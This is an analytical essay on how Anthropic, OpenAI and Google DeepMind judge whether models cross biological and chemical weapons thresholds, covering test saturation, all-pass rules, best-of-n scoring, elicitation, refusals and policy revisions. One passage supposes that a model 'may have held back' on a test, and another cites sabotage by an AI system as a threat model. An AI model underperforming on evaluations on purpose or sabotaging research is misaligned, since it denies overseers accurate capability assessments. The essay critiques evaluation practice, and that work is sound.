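A rule-out test can rule out a capability only while models fail it. In the November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out its higher thresholds was "becoming increasingly difficult", partly because the model was approaching or passing the tests meant for this. Anthropic decided that Opus 4.5 did not cross CBRN-4, the older threshold for helping state weapons programmes, but added that the rule-out was "less clear" than it would like. In a trial with experts, people with Opus 4.5 scored substantially higher and made fewer critical errors than people with earlier models, but errors still made their protocols unworkable.

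Better tests would have removed only some of this doubt. CBRN-4 was about raising a second-tier state programme to the level of a first-tier one, and Anthropic admitted that it had a limited understanding of such programmes, partly because the relevant information is restricted. It could not say very precisely which abilities would produce that improvement.

One of the automated tests for CB-2, the current threshold for novel weapons, requires the model to predict the properties of RNA sequences and design new ones. Anthropic compares the model's results with those of 57 people from the top of the American job market in machine learning for biology. It describes success as "necessary but insufficient" for the ability it worries about, so the test can rule CB-2 out but can't rule it in.

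Mythos 5 passed the test, beating the 90th percentile of human participants on prediction and, in one of its eight attempts, the best human on design. The test could then no longer support a finding that the model was below CB-2, and by Anthropic's description it could not support a finding that the model had reached CB-2 either. The decision therefore depended much more on the judgment of experts who had worked with the model.

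### The verdicts of 2026

For CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, Anthropic in effect puts the burden of proof on showing that a model is below the threshold. In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic writes that it is hard to be fully confident whether a model crosses CB-1, and that it would classify Mythos 5 as crossing it "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary". It adds that it may spend less effort on deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold when the safeguards for that threshold are already in place.

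The table gives the verdicts for models that Anthropic released in 2026. It draws on the Mythos 5 card and the model reports on Anthropic's Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026). For Mythos Preview, the CB-1 entry comes from *CB Threat Models*, hugobowne's unofficial summary of the model's card, and the CB-2 entry is an inference from Anthropic's later remark that its verdict on Mythos 5 was less clear than for previous models. Mythos and Fable models with the same number are the same model with different safeguards, and the Fable version is for general use.

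| Model | CB-1 | CB-2 | Biology safeguards for general users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Likely crossed | Not crossed | No general release |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (June) | Treated as crossed | Not crossed, but near the border | CB-1 safeguards plus limits on biology research |
| Opus 5 (July) | Treated as crossed | Not crossed | CB-1 safeguards |
| Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 (September) | Treated as crossed | Not crossed | CB-1 safeguards plus limits on biology research |
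| Opus 5.5 (September) | Treated as crossed | Not crossed | CB-1 safeguards plus limits on biology research |
| Sonnet 5.5 (September) | Treated as crossed | Not crossed | CB-1 safeguards |
| Haiku 5.5 (October) | Treated as crossed | Not crossed | CB-1 safeguards |

Anthropic called its verdict on Mythos 5 and CB-2 "much less clear and obvious" than for earlier models. Two biology experts rated Mythos 5 as equal to or better than a knowledgeable specialist. In a trial where five teams of three planned a catastrophic biological scenario, the teams reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, but all five plans had critical gaps. Reviewers found that the model tended to choose complicated designs over simple ones that were more likely to work, gave over-optimistic plans that it had to retract, and recovered badly when people pointed out its mistakes. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was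 too weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from critical errors to replace most forms of world-class expertise, though it thought the model might now be able to do so in a few areas.

The reasons have stayed much the same since. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 made modest gains on the automated tests but still had weak ideas and poor strategic judgement and calibration. Opus 5.5 performed about as well as Mythos 5.1. Expert red-teamers found that it struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented the literature because it relied on abstracts, and made scientific errors that users without expertise in the area missed. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, the outside assessment that agreed with the verdict on that model, notes that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in these exercises and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

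Anthropic judged the smaller models partly by comparing them with stronger ones. Opus 5.5 did not cross CB-2 and Sonnet 5.5 is less capable on most tests, so Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 5.5 did not cross it either. It gave Haiku 5.5 only automated tests, with no human experts or participants, and relied on the same kind of comparison. This is reasonable if abilities rise and fall together. They mostly do, although Haiku 5.5 beat both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on one part of the RNA test. With this method, a mistake about the strongest model would carry over to the weaker ones.

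Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Goel reports in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* that the company considers Fable 5.2's biology safeguards as robust as those of Fable 5.1, with fewer unnecessary blocks.

The last column of the table does not follow from the other two. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 have the same verdict on both thresholds, yet Anthropic limits biology research only with Opus 5.5. It evidently thinks Opus 5.5 is closer to CB-2, and it is probably right, but neither written threshold marks where those limits begin.

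### Do thresholds defined by an end state favour "not crossed"?

CB-2 describes an end state, in which a team completes the whole design and deployment of a novel weapon with the model in place of a rare specialist. Wording of this kind arguably tilts verdicts towards "not crossed", even without bad faith. Showing that a model has crossed the threshold requires evidence about the complete process, while denying it only requires naming a step that the model does badly. Nobody can ethically build a novel weapon to find out whether a model helps, so nobody can get the complete evidence, however capable the model becomes.

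One missing step can stop a weapon, but a team with millions of dollars and several PhDs can fill many gaps itself, and CB-2 depends only on whether the team still needs a world-leading specialist. Some gaps also close quickly. Anthropic lists invented citations and a tendency to lose track of constraints in long sessions among Mythos 5's weaknesses, and it expects that better prompting and tools could reduce both. Those would be poor reasons to deny that the model crossed the threshold. Anthropic did more than pick a convenient gap, because it based its denial mainly on weak ideas and poor recovery from errors. These are better reasons, since a team would plausibly hire the specialist to fix those weaknesses.

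Ethical tests can provide some of the evidence. Evaluators cannot test the whole process with a real weapon, but they can test whether a model replaces a specialist on a harmless problem of similar difficulty. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5 by pairing each of six biologists with an expert in using language models and asking the teams to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, and the teams took 16 hours.

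Anthropic called this its strongest single piece of evidence in favour of a CB-2 crossing, and suggested that access to the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That is a claim of non-inferiority, and six teams are too few to establish it. If specialist knowledge made no difference, non-specialists would take the top two places one time in five. If it made a moderate difference, they would do so less often, but still often enough that this result can't rule out such a difference. The teams also produced only plans and did no laboratory work. An exercise like this with thirty teams could give fairly good evidence that a model had replaced specialists, at least at the planning stage.

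CB-1 is the biggest problem for the argument that an end-state threshold forces a verdict of "not crossed". It describes an end state too, since it covers everything from obtaining a known weapon to deploying it. No one has run a complete test of that either, and reviewers keep finding steps that models do badly, yet Anthropic treats its recent models as having crossed. An end-state threshold forces "not crossed" only when the developer requires proof of a crossing, which is roughly how Anthropic has handled CB-2. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 near the border and had little confidence in the verdict, so if it had applied its CB-1 default to CB-2, it would have been hard to avoid treating the model as crossing.

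CB-2 also has a problem unrelated to the burden of proof. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 can probably speed up expert teams developing novel biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". A threshold for novel weapons seems like it should cover this, but CB-2 is about replacing scarce experts, and a model that makes existing experts faster does not necessarily replace any. Even perfect evidence of such help would leave the model below the threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on a later Anthropic document, thezvi accepts the replacement of experts as a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one. Intermediate warning levels might help with both problems if developers tied them to results they can measure.

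### Adding safeguards without finding a crossing

Anthropic has twice added safeguards despite an unclear verdict. When it released Opus 4 in May 2025, it turned on its ASL-3 protections without having determined that the model needed them. Anthropic described this in its announcement as erring on the side of caution, and it kept the option of removing the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

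By Anthropic's own summary, though, its policy at the time required the protections if a model had reached a threshold, and also if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic could not make that determination for Opus 4, so it had to apply the safeguards. A rule-out policy should work this way, with the burden of proof on the developer and safeguards required when the developer cannot meet it.

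The safeguards imposed a moderate burden. Anthropic reported that the classifiers added "moderate compute overhead" and would sometimes block legitimate questions, and the security side involved more than 100 controls. It designed the classifiers to stop extended help with weapons work, not to block every dangerous fact. The precaution also removed much of the reason to finish the original assessment, because the answer would no longer change which safeguards Anthropic used. In September 2026, 16 months after the release of Opus 4, Anthropic still wrote that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passed the lower threshold.

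The precaution for Fable 5 inconvenienced users much more. Anthropic was worried enough about Mythos 5 to add new classifiers to the general version, even though it had not found that the model crossed the CB-2 threshold. When these classifiers detect a biology request in Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model answers instead. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that this model was initially Opus 4.8 and that chemistry requests were also rerouted to it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, including ordinary questions about symptoms and lab results. Anthropic thought the alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months.

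An update in August cut these diversions by about 85% in Anthropic's testing. Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, so professional biologists and drug developers could not use it for much of their work. Anthropic offers vetted researchers separate access. In the same post, it wrote that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", meaning abilities the actor could not find elsewhere. This does not formally contradict the June verdict, because the CB-2 threshold is based on replacing specialists, not on uplift. But a reader who saw only that Fable 5 "does not cross the CB-2 threshold" would be unlikely to infer that it could provide significant uplift.

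These safeguards work only on people who access the model through Anthropic's products, which matters for the verdict. Anthropic thinks a sophisticated state that made a determined attempt would have a significant chance of reaching the unprotected model, for example by stealing its weights. It considered the overall risk of catastrophe from novel weapons low, but higher than for any previous model and very uncertain.

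A finding that Mythos 5 had crossed CB-2 might not have changed the safeguards on Fable 5 much, because Anthropic's current plan for a crossing is to extend protections to a wider set of uses, and it had already done that. But after such a finding, the wider protections would have been required by Anthropic's published plan for models at that level, so others could hold the company to them. As it is, the protections are voluntary, and Anthropic can decide for each new model whether to apply them.

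## Judgement calls in testing models and reading results

Anthropic ran eight biological tests on Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 besides the uplift trial and the long-form virology tasks. For some it published an exact rule for interpreting the score, and for others it relied on expert opinion or a comparison with older models. Opus 4 got the ASL-3 safeguards anyway, but these interpretations mattered for the findings that Sonnet 4 did not need ASL-3 and that neither model was close to needing ASL-4. At the time, Anthropic expected to require ASL-4 safeguards for models that could help state weapons programmes. Both findings depended on choices that another careful team might have made differently.

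### Setting aside a test that models pass

One of the eight was the Virology Capabilities Test, built by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and the older Sonnet 3.7 all beat the experts' average of 22.1%, so Sonnet 4 had reached the threshold under Anthropic's rule. But Anthropic considered the test saturated and still ruled out ASL-3 for Sonnet 4.

The argument for setting the test aside is that Anthropic had released Sonnet 3.7 with ordinary safeguards, so a test that Sonnet 3.7 passes cannot separate models that need stronger safeguards from models that don't. Sonnet 4 also scored lower than Sonnet 3.7. The argument holds only if ordinary safeguards were enough for Sonnet 3.7, and its pass was some evidence that they weren't. Setting the test aside also left Anthropic with one fewer way to show that Sonnet 4 was safe. A developer that kept dropping the tests its models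 passed would be left with only the tests they fail.

OpenAI kept the same test and raised the threshold score. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that score is 31%, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile would get. Astra scored 56%, and OpenAI counted this towards its finding that the model should have the safeguards for the High threshold.

Anthropic also discounted some results from a set of six computational biology tasks aimed at the higher threshold because of data leakage, meaning that a model could find or remember an answer instead of working it out. Outside partners had helped set a lower bound for each task, below which a model clearly could not do it. All the models were clearly below that bound on four tasks. On a fifth, half of the outputs from the two Claude 4 models were above it, and on the sixth a substantial number were. During the runs, Anthropic noticed that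 models could get very high scores on some tasks by searching the literature or recalling their training data.

Discounting such scores makes sense because the threat in question is work on new pathogens, whose properties nobody has published. But Anthropic did not name the affected tasks or publish scores without the leaked material, so a reader can't tell whether leakage explains the two higher results. Looking for leaks only after running a test also risks bias, because people search for errors after a surprisingly high score but usually not after a low one.

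OpenAI has made a similar correction. In April 2025, it reported that a version of its o3 model with browsing and no safeguards had scored 43% on questions about faulty laboratory procedures, just above the median expert's 42%. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent* system card, from July, gives the same model a lower score, below the expert median, after "further decontamination efforts". The correction did not help OpenAI avoid safeguards, because the same card announced a stricter verdict.

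### Requiring a pass on every test

LAB-Bench is a public set of multiple-choice questions about biological research. Anthropic used four of its parts: interpreting figures, understanding laboratory procedures, manipulating DNA sequences and planning molecular cloning. A model reached the threshold only if it performed at or above human level on all four. Opus 4 did so on three but missed the threshold because it was well below humans at interpreting figures.

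A rule like this is much harder to trigger than any one of its parts. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of passing each of four independent tests. Its chance of passing all four is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

If a model has an 80% chance of passing each of four independent tests for dangerous capabilities, it has a 41% chance of passing all four, an 82% chance of passing at least three, and a 99.8% chance of passing at least one. With ten such tests, its chance of passing all of them would be only 11%, so a developer that considers a model dangerous only if it passes every test could make that finding less likely just by adding tests. Real tests are not fully independent, because a model that is good at one kind of biology is usually good at others. If the model always either passed all four tests or failed all four, its chance of passing all four would be 80%, so the true figure is probably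 between 41% and 80%.

An all-pass rule is reasonable when an attacker needs every part. Another of Anthropic's tests required a model to produce a design that would both work and get past DNA synthesis companies' screening. Every model met one requirement or the other, but none met both in the same design. A design that fails either requirement is useless to an attacker, so Anthropic was right to insist on both.

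The four parts of LAB-Bench don't form a chain in this way. Someone with a science degree can read many figures without help, so they could still benefit from a model that matches experts at the other three tasks. Anthropic also ran LAB-Bench without search or bioinformatics tools, which an attacker would presumably use. OpenAI took a less demanding approach with Astra, giving it a precautionary High rating because it exceeded the thresholds on three of the four tests for that level.

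### Choosing how high to set the bar

The test of 33 questions about biological weapons, whose threshold Stein-Perlman called absurd, shows how much the level of a threshold can matter. To reach it, a model must beat the experts on at least 27 questions. A model exactly as good as the experts, with an even chance of beating them on each question, would do this about once in 6,000 tries.

That calculation leaves out ties, and so does Anthropic's published result. The rule counted questions on which a model matched or beat the experts, but Anthropic reported only the number on which each model beat them, which was 17 for both Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. If Opus 4 had tied on ten of the other 16 questions, it would have reached the threshold.

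One can defend a high bar for this test on the grounds that the model's answers need to be reliable, but reliability is measured by comparing them with the correct answers, not with an expert's. Anthropic used the model's answers as a proxy for what a novice could achieve with its help, and a novice may not notice when an answer is wrong. If making a weapon takes many steps, a model that is right about most of them may still lead the novice to fail. Anthropic also had results from people with general science degrees. The gap between their scores and the model's would have been a closer measure of how much the model could help such people, which is what CBRN-3 was about.

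OpenAI also has to choose how to measure expert ability. The *o3 and o4-mini system card* reports that an expert at the 80th percentile scored 63% on OpenAI's multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people rarely write down. The experts' consensus, meaning their most common answer to each question, scored 80%. OpenAI's o3 scored between the two, so it did better than about four in five individual experts but worse than the group. OpenAI now uses the consensus as the threshold for this test and the 80th percentile for the other three High tests. The consensus seems too strict for a threshold about novices, since few novices could consult even one expert, let alone a panel.

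### Counting one attempt or the best of thirty

Anthropic's creative biology test has questions about unusual ways to engineer harmless organisms. It is a weak proxy for the skills involved in designing new weapons. Opus 4 scored 0.45 on average, but 0.81 when Anthropic took the best of 30 attempts at each question. Sonnet 4's score rose from 0.37 to 0.74 with the same change.

Taking the best of many attempts can make a weak model look strong. If a model has a 5% chance of answering a question correctly, the chance that at least one of 30 independent attempts is right is

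1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79

Anthropic preferred the average because the answers are hard to verify, so an attacker would not know which of the 30 to trust. That is a good reason to use the average in this test. The best attempt would be more informative where an attacker could check the results, for example by running a piece of code. Anthropic used the more cautious best of five attempts for its long-form virology tasks, and it published both figures for creative biology.

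A reader can be badly misled if a report doesn't give a model's scores for both a single attempt and several attempts. Stein-Perlman reports in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that Google DeepMind first gave a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

### Comparing a model with its predecessor

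The creative biology test had no clear pass mark. SecureBio, which wrote it, expected human experts to score about 10%, but Sonnet 3.7 had already scored 41%. Anthropic therefore treated a score similar to Sonnet 3.7's as weak evidence that a new model was safe. Opus 4's average was 4 percentage points higher than Sonnet 3.7's, well within the margins of error.

If each new model scored 0.04 higher than the last, ten releases would raise the score from 0.41 to 0.81, and no single comparison would look alarming. Anthropic was aware of this problem, which it called "frog-boiling", and declined to use the test as strong evidence that the models were below the higher threshold. But it relied on a similar comparison in another test. An expert spent two days testing whether the models could help design novel weapons and found Opus 4 about as capable as Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had already judged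 to be far from that threshold.

Comparisons with an older model are still useful. A badly written question affects both models, so it distorts the difference between them less than it distorts either score. People have also used the older model for months, which provides some evidence of how dangerous it is. A developer can keep these advantages, and mostly avoid letting small increases in capability add up unnoticed, by comparing every new model with the same older model.

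### How hard testers try

A model's score also depends on how well testers elicit its abilities. Anthropic gave the Claude 4 models tools for the automated tests and rewrote its prompts after studying failed attempts. It also tested several versions of each model during training and reported all their scores to its decision-makers. This was cautious because the versions had different strengths, and the released one might not have been the best at biology.

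Outsiders can rarely tell whether a developer tried hard enough to get the best performance from a model. Stein-Perlman collected cases where someone else tried harder. Anthropic got 0.21 from one of its models on a set of AI research tasks, while METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had already got 0.51 from the same model. Other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyberattack tests and raised the score on one set from 5% to 100%. He calls these examples "cherry-picked", and none concerns weapons, but they show how much effort can affect scores. Even skilled testers can have problems. While SecureBio was testing ChatGPT agent, the product apparently changed and began to answer after a few seconds of reasoning instead of a long search. It then did worse than o3 on two sets of biology questions.

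The most thorough method is to retrain the model for the dangerous task. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI reports fine-tuning gpt-oss, a model whose weights it planned to publish, to be as good as possible at biology. Anyone who downloads such a model can do the same. An attacker who steals a private model's weights could too, so this test would also make sense for a developer that takes theft by states seriously. It makes less sense for a threshold about novices who use a company's website, because they could not retrain the model and the test would overstate the danger they pose.

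Refusals can also make a model look less capable than it is. A model with good safety training declines to answer some test questions, and its score drops if testers mark those refusals as wrong. OpenAI therefore reports a second score that counts every refusal as a success. The table gives both scores for Astra.

| Test for the High threshold | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
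|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Faulty laboratory procedures, published | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Faulty laboratory procedures, unpublished | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed two tests on the ordinary scores and three on the adjusted ones, which count every refusal as a success. The difference came from the tacit knowledge test, where the adjustment counted 16 more of the 60 questions as correct. This is generous, because Astra would probably have got some of those 16 wrong. If it had done as well on them as on the questions it answered, it would have scored about 86%, which is still above the threshold. OpenAI's adjustment therefore seems to have given the right result here.

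The second row is stranger, because Astra came out 17 months after o3 and is far more capable in general, yet even its adjusted score is only slightly above the 43% that OpenAI first reported for o3. Leaked answers had inflated o3's score, but it is still hard to believe that models improved so little at this task. The test may have flaws, or Astra may have held back in ways that were not counted as refusals. OpenAI used a version of Astra without refusal training for tests of the higher threshold, and that version's scores on these four tests would help to settle the question.

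### Which model gets tested

A developer also has to decide whether a new model needs testing at all. In 2025, Anthropic's policy required a full assessment only if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one fully assessed. This meant either a gain on automated tests equivalent to at least four times the effective compute, or six months' worth of fine-tuning and better elicitation. Effective compute counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power.

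Anthropic released Opus 4.1 in August 2025, about three months after Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), the new model met neither condition for mandatory new tests. Anthropic ran automated tests anyway, but left out human trials, expert red-teaming and government testing. Most scores barely changed. On creative biology, for example, Opus 4.1 scored 0.48 and Opus 4 scored 0.47. Because Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards, the only open question was whether Opus 4.1 had reached the higher threshold, and the small changes in scores made that unlikely.

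The rule sensibly compares each model with the last one that had a full assessment, not simply with the last release. Two successive threefold gains in effective compute would each be too small to trigger an assessment, but together they make a ninefold gain, which would trigger one. The first condition is the weak point, because Anthropic has to convert test scores into effective compute and the addendum does not explain how it did so.

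The dispute about OpenAI concerns a stronger way of running a model it had already tested. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of some models, and its *GPT-5* system card describes one of these as the ordinary model with a setting that uses parallel computation when it answers. Mahajan and a co-author (2026) pointed out in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* that OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026 but none for GPT-5.4 Pro, which they thought was probably the best model in the world for biological research. They had noticed the gap after accidentally spending $6,000 running LAB-Bench with GPT-5.2 Pro. Without tools, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 78.3% on interpreting figures, the part of the benchmark that had kept Opus 4 below Anthropic's threshold a year earlier.

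The authors later added a correction saying that Pro versions had lacked their own cards since o3-pro, that other people had already complained about this, and that Pro was probably not a separate model. A commenter suggested that OpenAI may think tests of the ordinary model should already show that it is safe even if someone builds a clever system around it. Anybody can ask a model the same question many times and have it choose the best answer.

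This is a fair defence if OpenAI tests the ordinary model with that much help. But OpenAI has acknowledged that the Pro setting can raise scores, and it measured GPT-5 Pro on its biological tests because GPT-5 was near the High threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* system card describes a similar policy, under which the company generally treats the ordinary model's results as "strong proxies" for Pro and tests Pro separately when it judges that the setting could materially affect the risk. The policy is sensible, but outsiders have to trust OpenAI's judgement about when Pro matters. The Pro setting also weakens Anthropic's reason for preferring average scores, because someone who can't tell which of 30 answers is right may be able to pay for a product that picks a good one.

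OpenAI has faced earlier complaints of this kind. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* notes that most of the scores for o1-preview came from a "near-final" version that was still in training, and that OpenAI released the model before finishing a hands-on laboratory test. Zvi objected in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that the card for the full o1 described a substantially weaker version than the one OpenAI released. Fortune reported in 2025 that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". That decision was defensible, since OpenAI's reasoning models beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks, but it meant that whether a model got a safety report depended on how it compared with the company's other products.

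### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached their verdicts in 2025

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), published in February, said that the company's models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats, which would give them a rating of High. In April, OpenAI used the same phrase for o3 and concluded that o3 was not High. In June, Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reported the company's warning about its next models. In July, OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent High.

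The automated test results don't explain the change. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on the virology questions. Like o3, it beat the 80th-percentile expert on tacit knowledge but fell short of the expert consensus, and it scored below the median expert on faulty laboratory procedures, as o3 did after the correction. Most of the new evidence came from people. SecureBio found that ChatGPT agent did better than o3 on tasks that required combining many sources. It also answered four out of ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature, while o3 averaged 1.5. Seven experts whom OpenAI invited thought that the agent could save trained researchers a lot of time, but that its errors could still set back someone with moderate experience by months.

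OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent met the definition of High. It explained that recent improvements might each look minor but could together carry a model across the threshold. Rating the model High took these gradual gains into account and was probably the right decision. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* says that the company's assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how people would make biological weapons, which is a good reason to act early. But the same reasoning would have supported a High rating for o3 three months earlier, and a reader could not have predicted from the o3 card which model would get that rating.

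Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached its critical level for CBRN. Stein-Perlman quotes the company's explanation that the model "does not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages". The company published results from six multiple-choice tests and mentioned open-ended red-teaming. Stein-Perlman complains that the report did not compare the model with humans, although the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) credits it with some human baselines. He could not tell whether Google DeepMind thought the model was weaker than an expert or thought it would be safe even if it were stronger.

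The words "consistently or completely" set a high bar, much like an all-pass rule. A model could help a great deal at most stages, or help at every stage but only some of the time, and still not meet the threshold. That may be appropriate for a threshold about severe harm, but Google DeepMind published less information than OpenAI or Anthropic that would let a reader check whether a model meets it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro because they were among the most detailed.

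Stein-Perlman's main complaint about all three companies is that their models often did well on the tests, but the companies did not explain why the models were safe anyway. He wants each company to say how it interprets its results and what would change its mind, which he thinks "should be easy".

The replies to his post were mixed. One commenter found the criticism circular, because somebody would have to decide what counts as a good test. Somebody would, but a company can state its own standard without anyone else agreeing to it. The commenter who defended high bars was puzzled that Anthropic treated Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 differently, since tests that are weak evidence of real ability should not separate two models. The models did differ quite a lot in the uplift trial, so Anthropic had some basis for this. Another commenter pointed out that companies want high scores on tests of general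 ability and low scores on tests of danger. He proposed linking the two, so that a model that passed a certain general benchmark would count as able to help with weapons. This would make it harder for a company to benefit from weak elicitation, because it would have to advertise a worse general score.

When someone asked why any of this mattered, Stein-Perlman answered that he did not expect test results to affect companies' decisions much. OpenAI's High rating for ChatGPT agent the following month is partial evidence against that view, because the assessment led to stronger safeguards, although it relied little on the automated scores.

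### Do developers now say what would change a verdict?

OpenAI has become more specific. The Astra card gives a numerical threshold for each test, explains where most of the numbers come from, and bases the High rating on the three thresholds that Astra exceeded. It says that laboratory studies of uplift might eventually change this conclusion, but doesn't specify what they would have to find.

For the Critical threshold, which covers help with novel weapons, OpenAI used four tests in which a model predicts the results of laboratory experiments. Astra scored below the threshold on every test, coming closest with a score of 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI says three of the test thresholds were difficult to set. It based them on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, calls them preliminary, and expects to change them. Disclosing this is more candid than reporting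 only a verdict. However, a low score on a new test may also be due to problems with the test. On an older test that OpenAI is retiring, Astra scored 0.0% and its predecessor 7.6%, and OpenAI found that a variable name in the test had given some versions of the model a hint about the answers.

Neither set of thresholds comes with a rule for combining the results. OpenAI rated Astra High because it passed three of four tests, but does not say whether two passes would have been enough, or how many of the four Critical tests a model would have to pass. Anthropic similarly does not define the "compelling evidence" that would overturn its default for CB-1.

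The missing rule will matter more as models become too capable for the tests to measure. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that Astra's predecessor scored higher than any human expert on each of SecureBio's knowledge benchmarks. OpenAI thinks two of the three High tests Astra passed may be saturated and is considering retiring both. If it does, Astra will have one pass and one fail on the remaining tests, even though its capabilities haven't changed.

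## How written thresholds and safeguards have been revised

Retiring a test changes the evidence about a model but not the written threshold. A developer can also revise the framework itself by rewording a capability threshold, changing the safeguards attached to it, or withdrawing a promise about what it will do if the safeguards aren't ready. Outsiders find a revision harder to spot than a generous reading of a test. When Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4 despite its middle-zone scores, the 50% line was still in the system card, so anyone could compare it with the decision. After a revision, the model complies with the current text, and a reader has to find the old text to notice the change.

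Anthropic (2026) keeps a public page with past versions of its policy and a dated note on each change. It issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026.

### Telling learning from convenience

A framework written for the models of 2023 was bound to need changes, so a revision proves little by itself. Its significance depends on its timing, whether it loosened or tightened the requirements, the company's stated reasons, how much notice the company gave, and whether the company would have met the old rule.

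Timing is the easiest of these to check. A company invites suspicion if it loosens a rule days before releasing a model that the rule would have constrained, but less so if it releases models often. If a company releases a major model every three months, a revision on a random date has about a 9% chance of falling within the eight days before a release. With monthly releases, the chance is about 26%.

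It matters whether a revision loosens or tightens the rules, because looser rules save a developer time and money and stricter ones usually don't. A single revision can loosen some rules and tighten others. The published reasons for a revision should be specific enough for an expert to dispute, and they should explain its timing. A reason that would have been just as good a year earlier doesn't explain why the company acted now. Advance notice lets outsiders object before the new rule takes effect. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company has to publish a revision by the day it takes effect, so it may give no advance notice.

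The most informative question about a revision is whether the company would have met the old rule. If it would have, it gained nothing from the revision for that release; otherwise, the revision turned a violation into compliance. Outsiders can rarely tell which without the company's help.

When Anthropic replaced the first version of its policy in October 2024, it reported four shortfalls from the previous year. It had finished its latest evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It had changed its tests of autonomous ability without updating the policy, although an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring an update. Some tests had lacked basic elicitation, such as taking the best of several attempts. Tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy required, a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic judged that none of these shortfalls had posed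 more than minimal risk.

The new version of Anthropic's policy extended the interval to six months and dropped the sixfold margin. By its own account, Anthropic had broken the old rules, and it then loosened them on the same points. A three-day delay is little reason to add three months, but Anthropic said the shorter interval had pushed its staff to test often instead of testing well, which a company could plausibly learn only by trying. Anthropic disclosed the shortfalls, so readers can judge its explanation for themselves.

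In the same revision, Anthropic made a larger change to CBRN assessments. It stopped specifying its evaluations in advance and required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. This made the policy stricter by putting the burden of proof on the company, but also looser, because outsiders lost the fixed tests that could have shown them that the case had failed. Anthropic argued that predefined tests could miss new dangers or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand.

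### The security change of May 2025

The ASL-3 security standard is meant to protect model weights against most attackers, including criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and Anthropic's employees. Until May 2025, the only employees it explicitly excluded from this group were highly sophisticated ones working under the influence of a state.

In February 2025, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet with ordinary safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after that launch to apply ASL-3 protections to its next most advanced model, even if it had not yet determined that the model needed them. On May 14 it issued version 2.2 of its policy, which narrowed the security standard. Eight days later it released Opus 4 and activated ASL-3 protections as a precaution.

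The new text excluded all "sophisticated" insiders. Anthropic defines this group by access instead of skill, and it includes anyone who has access to systems that process model weights or is allowed to request temporary access.

Anthropic called this a minor revision to a footnote. It argued that the danger at CBRN-3 comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a prompting method that reliably defeats the safeguards) than through theft. It added that few employees could steal a model, so they do not change the risk much. For its threshold on automated AI research, which also required ASL-3 security, it argued that the main danger was sabotage by the AI system itself, which does not require theft.

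This argument is about how likely theft of model weights is, since Anthropic agrees that such theft would be serious. In its report on activating ASL-3, Anthropic wrote that stolen weights would give an attacker the unrestricted access needed to ask the long series of questions at the centre of Anthropic's threat model.

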